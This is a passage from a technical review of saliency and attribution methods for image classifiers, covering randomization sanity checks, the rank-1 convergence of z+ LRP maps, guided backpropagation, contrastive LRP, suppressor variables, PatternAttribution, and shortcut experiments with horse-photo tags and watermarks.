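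Every attribution method tested produced a map that changed at least somewhat when the network was randomized, so they all pass by the yes-or-no standard that Binder and colleagues recommend. Used this way, the test is fair to every method but too weak to help anyone choose between them, as Yona and Greenfeld had feared.

### Which conclusions of 2018 still hold

The warning against judging maps by eye has held up best. None of the critics defends judging a map by how well it outlines the object, and the experiments with random weights, shuffled labels and edge detectors all show that a convincing map can come from a network that has learned nothing useful.

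Guided backpropagation still fails in a narrower sense. On standard image networks, its maps respond very little to the upper layers, where the network makes its final decision between classes. Sixt and colleagues supported this with a check that leaves the trained network intact, so the objection about half-random networks doesn't apply. They compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods that had failed the weight test, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. A map that is nearly the same for both classes does little to explain why the network chose one over the other.

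The broader statement that such methods are independent of the model and its training data is no longer supported. It rested partly on the bug, and guided backpropagation passes the test on tasks where the networks have to use different information. The results are still a reason for caution in displaying integrated gradients and gradient times input, because people looking at the overlay mostly see the input, even though the signs of these maps depend on the weights. The order of the methods in the 2018 results is not a good reason to prefer the gradient to the others, since an unknown amount of its advantage comes from noise.

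The test is still in use. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it among the measures of fidelity to the model. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applies the efficient version to classifiers of satellite and aerial scenes, and also compares the maps for different classes.

*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applies the older version of the test to a new method for explaining distances between embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent its inputs. With cascading randomization in either direction, the rank correlations with the original map ranged from −0.18 to 0.30, and the paper concludes that the maps depend strongly on the model. When the researchers randomized four layers separately, however, the correlation for one of them was 0.92, so the maps hardly depended on that layer.

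## Why some maps ignore the upper layers

The upper layers of a classifier use the patterns found by the lower layers to choose between classes. Maps made with the z+ rule and most other modified backward rules hardly change when someone randomizes the upper layers or requests a map for a different class. Sixt and colleagues traced this to the algebra of the backward pass.

### Mixing relevance layer by layer

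For a given input, the z+ rule acts on relevance as a matrix in each layer. The entry in row i and column j is the share of neuron j's relevance that goes to neuron i below it. The whole map is a product of these matrices:

R = Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ · v

Z₁ belongs to the layer next to the pixels and Zₙ to the top layer. The vector v contains the logit of the chosen class and zeros for all other classes. The matrices have no negative entries, because the z+ rule drops negative contributions. Each column sums to 1, because a neuron passes on all its relevance.

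Suppose a network has two neurons in every layer, and each neuron sends 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other. The matrix is then [[0.6, 0.4], [0.4, 0.6]] at every layer. The table shows how two opposite starting points change over four layers. The last column gives their cosine similarity, a·b/(‖a‖·‖b‖), which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

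| Layers passed | Starting at (1, 0) | Starting at (0, 1) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.923 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.997 |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) | 0.9999 |
| 4 | (0.5008, 0.4992) | (0.4992, 0.5008) | 0.999995 |

Each layer shrinks the difference between the two vectors to a fifth of its previous size. After four layers, a viewer could not tell from the two maps which neuron the relevance came from.

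Sixt and colleagues proved that this happens quite generally. If a sequence of non-negative matrices whose sizes stay bounded approaches a limit with no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles, the product of the matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, c·γᵀ, in which every column is a multiple of the same vector c. Multiplying this matrix by any vector v gives c·(γᵀv), where γᵀv is a single number. The vector that enters at the top can therefore change only the strength and sign of the map, and programs usually remove differences in strength when they rescale the map for display.

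The proof has a geometric picture. The columns of Z₁ are arrows with no negative coordinates, and they span a cone. Every column of Z₁·Z₂ is a sum of those arrows with non-negative weights, so it lies inside the cone. Each further layer produces a narrower cone inside the previous one. In the example, the first cone runs from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6) and the second from (0.52, 0.48) to (0.48, 0.52). The conditions exclude cases such as the identity matrix, which sends all of a neuron's relevance to a single neuron below without mixing it.

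The picture also shows why the upper layers, rather than the lower ones, stop mattering. A change to Z₁ moves the whole cone, while a change to Zₙ only moves an arrow within a cone that the lower layers have already narrowed.

The theorem concerns infinitely many layers, but VGG-16 has only sixteen, so the speed of convergence matters. In simulations with random matrices shaped like VGG-16's layers, the columns of the product approached each other exponentially fast. After seven multiplications they were identical to within the computer's rounding error, and setting half the entries to zero slowed this only a little. Real convolution layers converge more slowly across the picture, because each neuron connects only to a small patch and relevance takes several layers to spread. Dense layers connect every neuron to every neuron below, so a single dense layer mixes relevance from the whole picture.

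The w² rule and the rule for bounded pixels also produce non-negative shares, so the theorem applies to deep Taylor decomposition as a whole. The method's developers had made positivity a requirement for a good map, and that requirement causes the convergence. Montavon and colleagues preferred the z+ rule for the deeper GoogLeNet because it was more stable, and some of that stability may be convergence. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that the same overview advised keeping the number of dense layers low so that relevance would not lose its connection to the predicted concept.

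### Convergence in trained networks

Besides VGG-16 and ResNet-50, Sixt and colleagues tested a small network with four convolution layers and two dense ones, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. In one example, they made z+ maps of the same picture for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on VGG-16. With both maps scaled from 0 to 1, their difference had an L1 norm (a measure of its absolute size) of only 0.000371. Their random-logit test, which compares maps for the correct class and a random one, showed the same pattern across all 200 images.

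To see where the information disappears, they introduced a measure called cosine similarity convergence. They replaced the relevance at some layer with random vectors drawn from a normal distribution, passed these down by the usual rule, and computed the cosine similarity between them at each lower layer. In convolution layers, they compared the vectors separately at each position in the image. They used five random vectors per image, which gave 1,000 paths in total.

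The similarity rose to at least 0.99 for every method except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT. The methods that reached this level included the z+ rule, guided backpropagation and PatternAttribution, which estimates its root from data. The z+ rule was among the fastest to converge, with a median similarity above 0.999999 even in the small six-layer network.

Like the random-logit test, this measure keeps the trained weights, so it provides stronger evidence than randomizing them. But a low similarity doesn't show that a rule is good, because a rule that assigned relevance at random would also score near zero.

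Sixt and colleagues suggest several reasons why few people had noticed the problem. Without a known correct map, people can easily blame the network for a strange explanation. The standard test pictures also tend to show one object, so a map that marks the object looks right for whichever class the user asks about. And in some applications, ignoring the upper layers may do little harm. They argue that local low-level features in brain scans are enough to predict Alzheimer's disease, and that the scans contain little conflicting evidence.

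### What negative shares preserve

LRP-0 avoids this problem because its matrices contain negative entries. If we replace the matrix in the example with [[1.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 1.5]], the columns still add up to 1, so relevance is conserved. Relevance that starts at (1, 0) becomes (8.5, −7.5) after four layers, and relevance that starts at (0, 1) becomes (−7.5, 8.5). The difference between the two doubles at every layer instead of shrinking. The example also shows a drawback, since the total relevance of 1 is now the sum of two much larger numbers that nearly cancel. In a ReLU network, LRP-0 equals gradient times input, and its maps share the gradient's noise.

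A few negative entries aren't enough to prevent convergence. The alpha-beta rule still converged with α = 2 and β = 1, a common setting, giving clean maps that depended little on the class. With α = 5 and β = 4, convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50, and the maps depended more on the class but were noisy.

DeepLIFT handles positive and negative relevance separately, but lets each affect the other. A negative weight turns negative relevance positive and positive relevance negative. Sixt and colleagues tested a version that removed this exchange by passing positive relevance only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative ones. This produces two separate chains of matrices. The positive chain converges by the theorem, and so does the negative one, because the product of two non-positive matrices is non-negative. The altered version did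 converge in the experiments, which is good evidence that the exchange keeps DeepLIFT from converging.

### How guided backpropagation recovers the picture

The theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation. That method multiplies by the ordinary weights, which can be negative, and discards negative values at every ReLU, so its backward pass isn't a fixed product of matrices. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) had already given a different explanation, that the method partly reconstructs the input picture.

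The analysis begins with a network that has one convolution layer of random filters, a ReLU and random output weights. At each patch of the picture, guided backpropagation adds up the active filters that have a positive output weight. Each of these filters has a part that points along the direction of the patch and a part at right angles to it. The parts at right angles point in all directions and average out. The parts along the patch all point the same way, because a filter is active only if its dot product with the patch is positive. The sum therefore resembles the patch, and the sums for all the patches together resemble the picture, whatever the class.

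The plain gradient uses the same active filters but multiplies them by output weights of both signs, so the patches cancel and leave random noise.

Image recovery requires enough filters for the averaging to work, and fewer are needed when the filters are small. Nie and colleagues estimate that a network needs at most about 1,000 filters of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours to bring the error below 0.1. The effect is hard to produce without local filters. A fully connected network with 70,000 hidden neurons produced a poorer image than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

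Training makes the recovery partial because the first layer learns filters that respond mostly to edges, so patches without edges drop out. Higher layers remove more. Nie and colleagues argue that the remaining picture is the same for every class because the weights into different neurons of VGG-16's first dense layer have almost the same distribution. This step is less rigorous than the rest, since two neurons can have identical histograms of weights and still respond to different patterns.

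The experiments support the conclusion better than the histograms do. On 10,000 ImageNet pictures, maps for two randomly chosen classes were much closer together under guided backpropagation than under the gradient. Noise accounts for some of the gap, because two noisy maps are far apart anyway. Nie and colleagues also altered a picture of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed significantly, but the guided map hardly changed. When they kept VGG-16's trained convolution layers but randomized its dense layers, the guided map looked almost the same as it did for the fully trained network.

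Training determines which patches survive in a guided backpropagation map. Yona and Greenfeld's networks produced different guided maps for the same picture after training on different tasks. The conclusion that guided backpropagation is in principle unrelated to the network's decisions therefore goes too far.

### Alignment with the input

In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer a single account of guided backpropagation, LRP's z+ rule, deep Taylor decomposition and RectGrad, a relative of guided backpropagation that also discards small values. All four filter out negative signals during the backward pass and combine the weights of active neurons, and the result tends to align with the input.

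The two-input network shows the basic effect. At (1, 2) both hidden neurons are active, so their weight vectors, (1, 1) and (3, −1), have positive dot products with the input. Any sum of these vectors with positive coefficients also has a positive dot product with the input. The table uses the three output formulas from the randomization example.

| Output | Gradient | Gradient · input | Guided map | Guided map · input |
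|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2·h1 − h2 | (−1, 3) | 5 | (2, 2) | 6 |
| h1 − 2·h2 | (−5, 3) | 1 | (1, 1) | 3 |
| −h1 + 2·h2 | (5, −3) | −1 | (6, −2) | 2 |

The product of the gradient and the input equals the score, so it is negative when the score is negative. The product of the guided map and the input stays positive in all three rows, even when the network's output is evidence against the class.

This helps to explain why random weights can produce a convincing map. Randomization activates a different set of neurons, but their weights also point partly toward their input, so adding those weights up gives a similar picture. Removing weights is different because nothing replaces them. Zheng and colleagues found that removing weights changed the maps while randomizing them did not. It is therefore misleading to describe such maps as independent of the weights. They require weights of roughly the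 right kind, but many different sets will work, including untrained ones.

The alignment account explains why the maps resemble the picture, but the rank-1 theorem is still needed to explain why the choice of class has so little effect on them under the z+ rule.

### Restoring the differences between classes

Some researchers had noticed earlier that maps for different classes look alike, and had proposed fixes. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) applied the z+ rule to the layers above the first in AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. The maps for the three most likely classes were almost identical, and a single map for ten randomly chosen classes together looked nearly the same as those three. For a picture of a zebra and an elephant, the map for each class marked both animals.

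They blamed the pattern of active ReLUs and the positions selected by max-pooling (which keeps only the largest value in a small area), because these are the same for every class. Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation because the gradient passes through the same ReLUs and pooling positions, yet changes a great deal from class to class. The shared pattern therefore can't be a sufficient cause.

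Gu and colleagues' remedy, contrastive LRP, doesn't depend on their diagnosis. It computes a second map for the opposite of the class and subtracts it:

R(contrastive) = max(0, R − R(opposite))

The opposite is either all the other classes, with the score spread evenly over them, or the same class with its top weights negated. Both versions separated the zebra from the elephant. Gu and colleagues tested the maps on 50,000 ImageNet pictures by covering a 9 × 9 pixel patch around the most relevant point and measuring how much the activation for the correct class fell.

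| Method | Average fall, AlexNet | Average fall, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| LRP, z+ rule | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, negated weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |

The gain is clear on AlexNet but small on VGG-16, where guided backpropagation did best even though its maps hardly depend on the class. The test isn't a good measure of how well maps distinguish classes, because when a picture has one main object, a method can do well just by finding that object.

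In the four-layer example, the subtraction turns (0.5008, 0.4992) and (0.4992, 0.5008) into (0.0016, 0), and rescaling for display turns that into (1, 0). This restores the class difference, but it comes from 0.16% of the relevance. With more neurons per layer, these small remainders usually align with one another too, so adding layers would make the contrastive maps for different pairs of classes alike, apart from their signs. Sixt and colleagues accordingly find that contrastive LRP does not prevent the convergence. They conclude the same about a contrastive form of Excitation Backprop, another method based on the z+ rule. It introduces negative entries only in the final dense layer, and more dense layers below would make its maps insensitive to the class again.

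Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, compare all the classes instead. A pixel with positive relevance stays in the map only if its relevance is higher for the chosen class than for any other, and a pixel with negative relevance stays only if its relevance is lower for the chosen class than for any other. They applied this rule to gradient times input and to LRP. On VGG-19, the resulting gradient times input map went almost blank when they randomized any layer.

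That result is nearly automatic because, with random weights and k classes, the chosen class wins a given pixel with a probability of about 1/k, or 0.1% for 1,000 classes. The competition does remove pixels that support every class equally, which helps someone asking why the network chose one class over another. But the remaining pixels keep their values from the underlying method, so any convergence in that method remains too.

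Composites use different rules in different layers. Sixt and colleagues tested versions with LRP-0 in the dense layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolution layers. On VGG-16, relevance no longer converged in the dense layers, and the maps responded to randomization. But relevance still converged in the convolution layers, so the upper layers could strengthen or weaken regions of the map but couldn't change the details within them. Sixt and Landgraf describe the result as a fixed map that the dense layers rescale on a coarse grid, for example 8 × 8 if the last convolution layer has that size.

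Kohlbrenner and colleagues saw their composites separate a dog from a cat beside it, which needs only a coarse grid. A coarse grid can't show which details of the cat favoured "Persian cat" over another breed. On ResNet-50 the composites didn't even prevent convergence across the whole picture. That network has only one dense layer, but its last convolution layers work on a 7 × 7 grid, so a few 3 × 3 filters can mix relevance from all positions. Montavon's recipe for VGG-16 uses the epsilon and gamma rules in the convolution layers above the first. These rules retain some negative entries, so the measurements on alpha-beta composites don't show how strongly the recipe converges.

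### The right object but the wrong question

The main evidence for the z+ rule comes from a task in which researchers know where the relevant object is. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, paired computer-generated scenes of simple objects with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" They measured how much of a map's relevance fell on the object in question. The z+ rule did particularly well, which seems impossible if its maps ignore the upper layers. Arras and colleagues suggested that the convergence might become dominant only in very deep networks, but the six-layer CIFAR-10 network is evidence against that.

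Sixt and Landgraf rebuilt the experiment with a network that answered 93.47% of the questions correctly, against 93.3% for the original. For 1,000 z+ maps, they changed either the question or the answer to be explained, replacing the correct answer with a wrong one from the same category. The relevance moved to other objects when they changed the question, but the map stayed visually the same when they changed the answer.

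They found the reason in the network's design, which forms all 4,096 pairs of positions on an 8 × 8 grid and attaches an encoding of the question to each pair. The question therefore affects the activations in the layers that follow. The z+ shares depend on those activations, so positions that match the question get more relevance as it passes back through the layers. The answer enters only at the top, where the convergence removes its effect.

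The replication confirms what Arras and colleagues observed but rejects their explanation. Sixt and Landgraf call the influence of the question an information leak, which is a little unfair, because the question is a legitimate input and a good map should depend on it. Their test with wrong answers is also less damaging than it looks, because the evidence for "metal" and "rubber" lies on the same sphere, and even a perfect map would mark that sphere for either answer. But the maps for the two answers should differ in their signs and in the details within the sphere, and the z+ maps didn't. They could show a user which object the network had examined, but not why it answered "metal" instead of "rubber".

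## Relevance to the model and information about the label

Knowing which object a network relied on is useful, but people usually infer more from a highlighted feature. If the map for a brain scan marks one region, a reader will probably assume that the region is related to the disease. That assumption can be wrong even when the map describes the network correctly, because a network may need a feature that carries no information about the label.

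### A feature that only cancels noise

Suppose that the label y is either 1 or −1 and a model receives two measurements:

x1 = y + d, x2 = d

The noise d is independent of the label y. The best model, f = x1 − x2, recovers y exactly. It couldn't do this without x2, even though x2 alone is useless for predicting y. Statisticians call x2 a suppressor, a feature that is independent of the label but helps a model cancel noise in another feature.

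*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example from brain recordings in which one channel picks up a brain response mixed with the heartbeat and another picks up only the heartbeat. A classifier can use the second channel, the suppressor, to cancel the heartbeat in the first, and can even give the suppressor the larger weight. In a second example, two classes differ only in x1, but the noise in x1 and x2 is correlated. The best linear classifier gives x2 twice the weight of x1. The correlation with the label is 0.83 for x1 alone, 0.04 for x2 alone and 0.92 for the classifier's output.

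Attribution methods also assign relevance to suppressors. If y = 1 and d = 3, the input is (4, 3) and the score is 1. The model is linear, so LRP-0, integrated gradients and Shapley values with a zero baseline all give the map (4, −3). If d is −3 instead, the input is (−2, −3) and the map is (−2, 3). The label and the score are the same, but both relevances have changed sign because of d, which is noise unrelated to the label.

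Observational Shapley values take correlations into account, but they still give credit to a suppressor like x2. If d follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, they are (0.71, 0.29) at the input (4, 3). The suppressor gets credit because x1 = 4 could mean a label of 1 with noise of 3 or a label of −1 with noise of 5, and x2 shows which is correct. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* describes this as a conditional dependence, in which x2 is informative about the label only once x1 is known.

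### Should the map highlight it?

A map meant to describe the model should assign nonzero relevance to x2, because replacing the 3 in x2 with 0 changes the output from 1 to 4. An engineer whose second sensor might fail needs to know about this dependence, and a map with zero relevance for x2 would hide it.

If people read a relevance map as a finding about the data, it shouldn't highlight a feature that carries no information about the label by itself, even if the model uses that feature. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) describes a disease that is equally common in both sexes and a physiological measure, such as a blood marker, whose normal level differs between them. A model diagnoses the disease better if it subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A clinician who sees relevance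 assigned to sex may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease, or may know that it doesn't and reject a good model.

The map (4, −3) does not show which kind of feature x2 is. If the two measurements were independent, the same weights would mean that each contributes its own evidence about the label. Telling these cases apart requires data as well as the model.

### Weights and patterns

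Haufe and colleagues distinguish between a model's filter, the weights that extract the signal from the measurements, and its pattern, which lists how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. A surgeon deciding where it is safe to cut needs the pattern, while someone building a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate needs a good filter.

For a linear model with one output, Haufe and colleagues calculate the pattern from the weights w and the covariance matrix of the inputs, Σ:

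a = Σ·w / var(f)

The pattern equals the covariance of each input with the model's output, divided by the output's variance. In the standard case, x1 has a covariance of 1 with the output and x2 has a covariance of 0, so the filter (1, −1) becomes the pattern (1, 0). In the example with the doubled weight, the pattern is again proportional to (1, 0). Filters and patterns are proportional only when the inputs are uncorrelated, which is rare in brain recordings.

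We can use the pattern to answer the question about the data, but it describes the model poorly. Suppose we add two measurements: x3 = y + e, where e is separate noise, and x4, which is unrelated to everything else. The model x1 − x2 is already perfect and uses neither.

| Feature | Associated with the label? | Weight in the model | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = y + d | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| x2 = d | No | −1 | 0 |
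| x3 = y + e | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| x4 = unrelated noise | No | 0 | 0 |

The pattern marks x3, which the model does not use, and leaves out x2, which it needs. Haufe and colleagues note that, for a model fitted by ordinary least squares, one can find the pattern from the covariance of each input with the label, without using the model.

The 2013 examples don't show how often suppressors mislead people in practice. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, objected that the signals in those examples were unusually weak. They took recordings from 38 electrodes in the brain of a resting epilepsy patient, invented an experiment with two conditions, and added an artificial response to some electrodes in one condition. They varied how many electrodes had the response and how strong it was, and trained two kinds of linear classifier.

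Electrodes without the response got high weights only when the signal was weak, and they rarely reached the top ten. This is plausibly because the classifier gains little from cancelling noise when the signal is strong. The obvious alternative, testing each electrode separately, produced false positives when the signal was strong. So weights can be a fair guide to the data, but Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda admit that it is hard to know whether they are for a given real problem. Their simulation also used background noise from only one patient.

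### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, extended patterns to deep networks. In the standard case at (4, 3), their division of the input into signal and distractor gives a signal of (1, 0) and a distractor of (3, 3), which the weights cancel. Multiplying each part by the weights splits the LRP-0 map:

(4, −3) = (1, 0) + (3, −3)

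The distractor's two contributions cancel when the model adds them, but the map shows them separately. Kindermans and colleagues blame this for much of the noise in LRP-0 maps of photographs.

Their remedy is to learn from data which part of each neuron's input is signal. For a linear neuron with sum z, they estimate the pattern as a = cov(x, z)/var(z), the same as in the 2013 paper. A ReLU neuron only has to cancel distractors when it is active, so they estimate separate patterns for inputs that switch the neuron on and inputs that leave it off. The pattern for the active side is

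a₊ = (E₊[x·z] − E₊[x]·E[z]) / (w·E₊[x·z] − w·E₊[x]·E[z])

where E₊ is an average over the inputs that activate the neuron.

PatternNet runs the gradient's backward pass with the patterns in place of the weights, to show what signal the network detected. PatternAttribution uses the weights multiplied by the patterns, to show how much each part of the signal contributed. In the standard case, PatternAttribution gives (1, 0) whatever the noise is. Its root point, the distractor (3, 3), gives an output of zero.

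Kindermans and colleagues tested whether distractors matter in a real network, VGG-16. They subtracted the estimated signal from each neuron's input and measured how well a linear formula could still predict the neuron's output from the remainder. The better the signal estimate, the less accurate this prediction should be. Beyond the first layer, estimates based on the weights were hardly better than estimates based on random directions, while those based on the learned patterns were much better. This suggests that the weights of a trained image network mainly cancel distractors, as in the linear example.

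They also replaced patches of 9 × 9 pixels with their average colour, starting with the most relevant. The network's confidence fell fastest when the patches were ranked by PatternAttribution with the two-sided patterns. With the simpler linear patterns, it fell more slowly than with LRP-0, although those patterns are exactly right for a linear model.

PatternAttribution has its own problems as an explanation of a network's decision. It treats whatever varies with each neuron's output as signal, and that output need not be the label. Its relevance also converges from layer to layer, so its maps depend little on the chosen class.

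### Requiring an association with the label

Wilming and colleagues turned the objection to suppressors into a criterion. A feature may count as important only if it has a statistical association with the label:

important features ⊆ {i : xᵢ is not independent of y}

This condition is necessary but not sufficient, since a model may ignore some informative features. It also makes it possible to build test data with a known answer. They generated 100 data sets of 1,000 small images, 8 × 8 pixels each, and trained linear classifiers to separate two classes. The class signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right. The upper right corner was therefore a suppressor, useful only for removing the distractor from the upper left.

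They scored the maps by AUROC, which here is the probability that a random signal pixel gets higher relevance than a random pixel without signal. Random guessing scores 0.5. When the signal was strong enough for nearly perfect classification, patterns, PatternNet and PatternAttribution approached a perfect score. LRP, deep Taylor decomposition and SHAP did moderately well, and LIME stayed around 0.6. LRP gave the distractor in the upper right much more relevance than the undisturbed signal in the lower left.

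The ranking largely reflects the criterion. This benchmark treats the pattern that generated the data as the correct answer, which favors methods that estimate patterns. The classifiers did use the upper right corner, so a map that marks it describes them correctly. The highest-ranked maps of single images barely resembled those images and looked much like the average map for the whole data set. Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing a feature's influence on a model can be useful, for instance in debugging, but consider it insufficient without the distribution of the data.

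*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) argues that most practical uses of attribution depend on the criterion. Someone looking for unknown causes of a disease, or checking whether a model relies on a patient's race, would be misled if the attribution highlighted a feature that only removes noise. The paper also questions what "using a feature" means. In the standard case, the output always equals y and is therefore statistically independent of x2. If the heartbeat changes, both channels change and the output stays the same.

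That last point holds for changes in the world, but setting the input x2 alone changes the model's output, so x2 is a cause of the output in Janzing and colleagues' sense. Both sides describe the example correctly but ask about different interventions.

The criterion has a more serious weakness, because it examines features one at a time. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins shows heads. Each coin is independent of the label, but together they determine it. Under the criterion, both coins are unimportant, so a correct map would mark neither. *Explainable AI needs formalization* itself cites diseases that depend on complex gene interactions as a reason to want explanations, but genes that interact as the coins do would fail the test. Photographs raise a similar difficulty. Wilming and colleagues concede that if objects of all classes can appear anywhere in the picture,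 a single pixel's values may be distributed much the same in every class.

### The tag on the horse photographs

Unlike a suppressor, a shortcut carries information about the label in the training data. The source tag that Lapuschkin and colleagues found was distinctive of the horse photographs. The tag met the statistical criterion and the classifier relied on it, so a map should have highlighted it under either sense of relevance.

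The classifier was a Fisher vector model, which summarises small local patterns in a grey version of the picture and passes the summaries to a linear classifier. It summarises the whole picture, three strips and four quarters separately. A tag that is usually in the same corner therefore usually affects the same inputs, which makes it easy to learn. The tags were in Pascal VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 pictures, and nobody had reported them even though the collection had been a standard benchmark for years.

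The Fisher vector model's accuracy did not reveal its reliance on the tag. Its average precision on horses was 80.45%, close to the 81.60% of a neural network that Lapuschkin and colleagues adapted to the same task. But the neural network's maps centred on the horse and rider, and cutting out the tag barely changed its prediction or its map. The researchers suggest that earlier training on the much larger ImageNet collection had already given the network good detectors for animals.

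To check whether the tag mattered in more than a few pictures, they shrank the maps of all the horse pictures and clustered them by similarity. The Fisher vector model's maps fell into four groups. One marked a horse and rider, another marked hurdles and other parts of a riding competition, and the other two marked the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures. The neural network's maps formed a single group.

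Neither attribution nor a test of association could have shown that the tag was a bad basis for classification. A symptom of a disease, a cause of it and a photographer's habit can all correlate equally with a label. People have to judge from other knowledge whether the correlation will hold where they want to use the model.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

The horse study had no control group of classifiers trained on pictures with tags unrelated to the label. The watermark experiment in *Feature salience* included one and used 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs in three training settings. In the confounded setting, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a pale, translucent watermark near the top of the picture. In the balanced setting, half of each class had it, and in the third setting no picture did. The researchers trained convolutional networks with five random starting points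 on each of five splits of the data.

The table gives each group's AUROC, which here is the probability that a random dog gets a higher score for "dog" than a random cat.

| Training setting | Tested on confounded pictures | Tested on balanced pictures | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

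The drop from 0.92 to 0.79 shows that the confounded networks had learned the shortcut. The balanced networks performed no worse when the watermark began to predict the class, so they had apparently learned to ignore or subtract it.

The researchers then made maps for 1,440 test pictures, each with and without the watermark. They used integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (a gradient-based approximation of SHAP), LRP with the epsilon rule, LRP with the alpha-beta rule, and deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation. For each map, they divided the average absolute relevance of the watermark's pixels by the average for the whole picture. With the watermark present, the ratio was typically about 2, so the watermark, which covered 12% of the picture, received about a quarter of the total absolute relevance. Without the watermark, the ratio for the same pixels was about 1.

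Across the three settings, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the network came from the confounded or the balanced setting explained only 2% or 3%. The difference between these two settings went in the expected direction for every method, but it was too small to help anyone looking at a map. The watermark received the most relevance in networks trained on images without watermarks.

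A second study varied the brightness of 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles. Networks that had learned to associate darkness with animals and brightness with vehicles fell from an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.64 when the association disappeared. For every method except deconvolution, the share of relevance on brightness rose in brighter pictures and fell in darker ones, whatever the network had learned. *Feature salience* concludes that the visual prominence of a feature drives these maps more than its information about the label. (Adebayo and colleagues' comparison with an edge detector had pointed the same way.)

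### Back to the horse classifier

The 2019 discovery still holds despite these results, because the evidence for it came from cutting and pasting the tag, not from the brightness of the corner in the map. The map only had to draw attention to the corner, and a map that marked every conspicuous object might have done that too.

In the horse study, the tag was equally visible to both models, but only the maps of the model that relied on it marked it. The tag's prominence alone doesn't explain this difference. The comparison isn't clean, though, because Lapuschkin and colleagues used the alpha-beta rule throughout the neural network and other rules for the Fisher vector model. *Feature salience* presents its LRP settings as those of the 2019 study, but it applied them only to convolutional networks, and the model that relied on the tag was the Fisher vector model.

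The paper's use of absolute values may hide part of what the networks learned. In the standard case, the distractor contributes 3 and −3, which sum to zero. Two pixels that both supported "dog" might contribute 3 and 3. The average absolute relevance is the same in both cases, although the model cancels the feature in the first and uses it as evidence in the second. A network from the balanced setting could be cancelling the watermark in this way. The paper uses absolute values to measure general importance without reference to a class. Many users view maps this way, so the result applies to common practice, but it doesn't establish that the signed maps were equally uninformative.

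The researchers calculated the 3% figure over pictures with and without watermarks together, and for the confounded and balanced networks the watermark's presence already accounted for 61% to 70% of the variation. For LRP with the epsilon rule, presence explained 70% and training 3%, so training accounted for about a tenth of the remaining variation. That is still a small share for networks that treated the watermark so differently.

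Even the networks trained without watermarks reacted to them. Their AUROC was 0.90 on clean pictures but 0.85 when most dogs and few cats had a watermark, so some relevance on the watermark may have been correct. AUROC measures only how well a network ranks a whole set of pictures. A more direct test would compare the relevance on the watermark in each picture with the change in that network's score when the watermark is removed.

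Default settings also affect the results. The researchers reversed the colour coding, so that bright pixels had low values, and trained new networks, which were about as accurate as the originals. But the watermark now lowered the relative relevance of its area under Gradient SHAP and LRP with the epsilon rule, and in two of the three settings under integrated gradients. These methods compare pixels with zero, which now meant white instead of black, so this is another case of the baseline problem. The alpha-beta rule and deconvolution still gave the watermark extra relevance. The researchers deliberately didn't tune the methods, arguing that users rarely have the correct answers needed for tuning, and that a method tuned to find known objects is poorly suited to finding unknown ones.

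The results for pictures without watermarks are harder to explain as a correct response to a conspicuous object. For a confounded network, a missing watermark was evidence for "cat", just as the blank top of a 4 is evidence against "9". The watermark always had the same position in this experiment, so a map could have marked the place where it was missing, but that area got only about average relevance. A comparison with black cannot reliably reveal this evidence, because the relevant alternative is the same picture with the watermark added.

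## Testing maps by removal, planted answers and use

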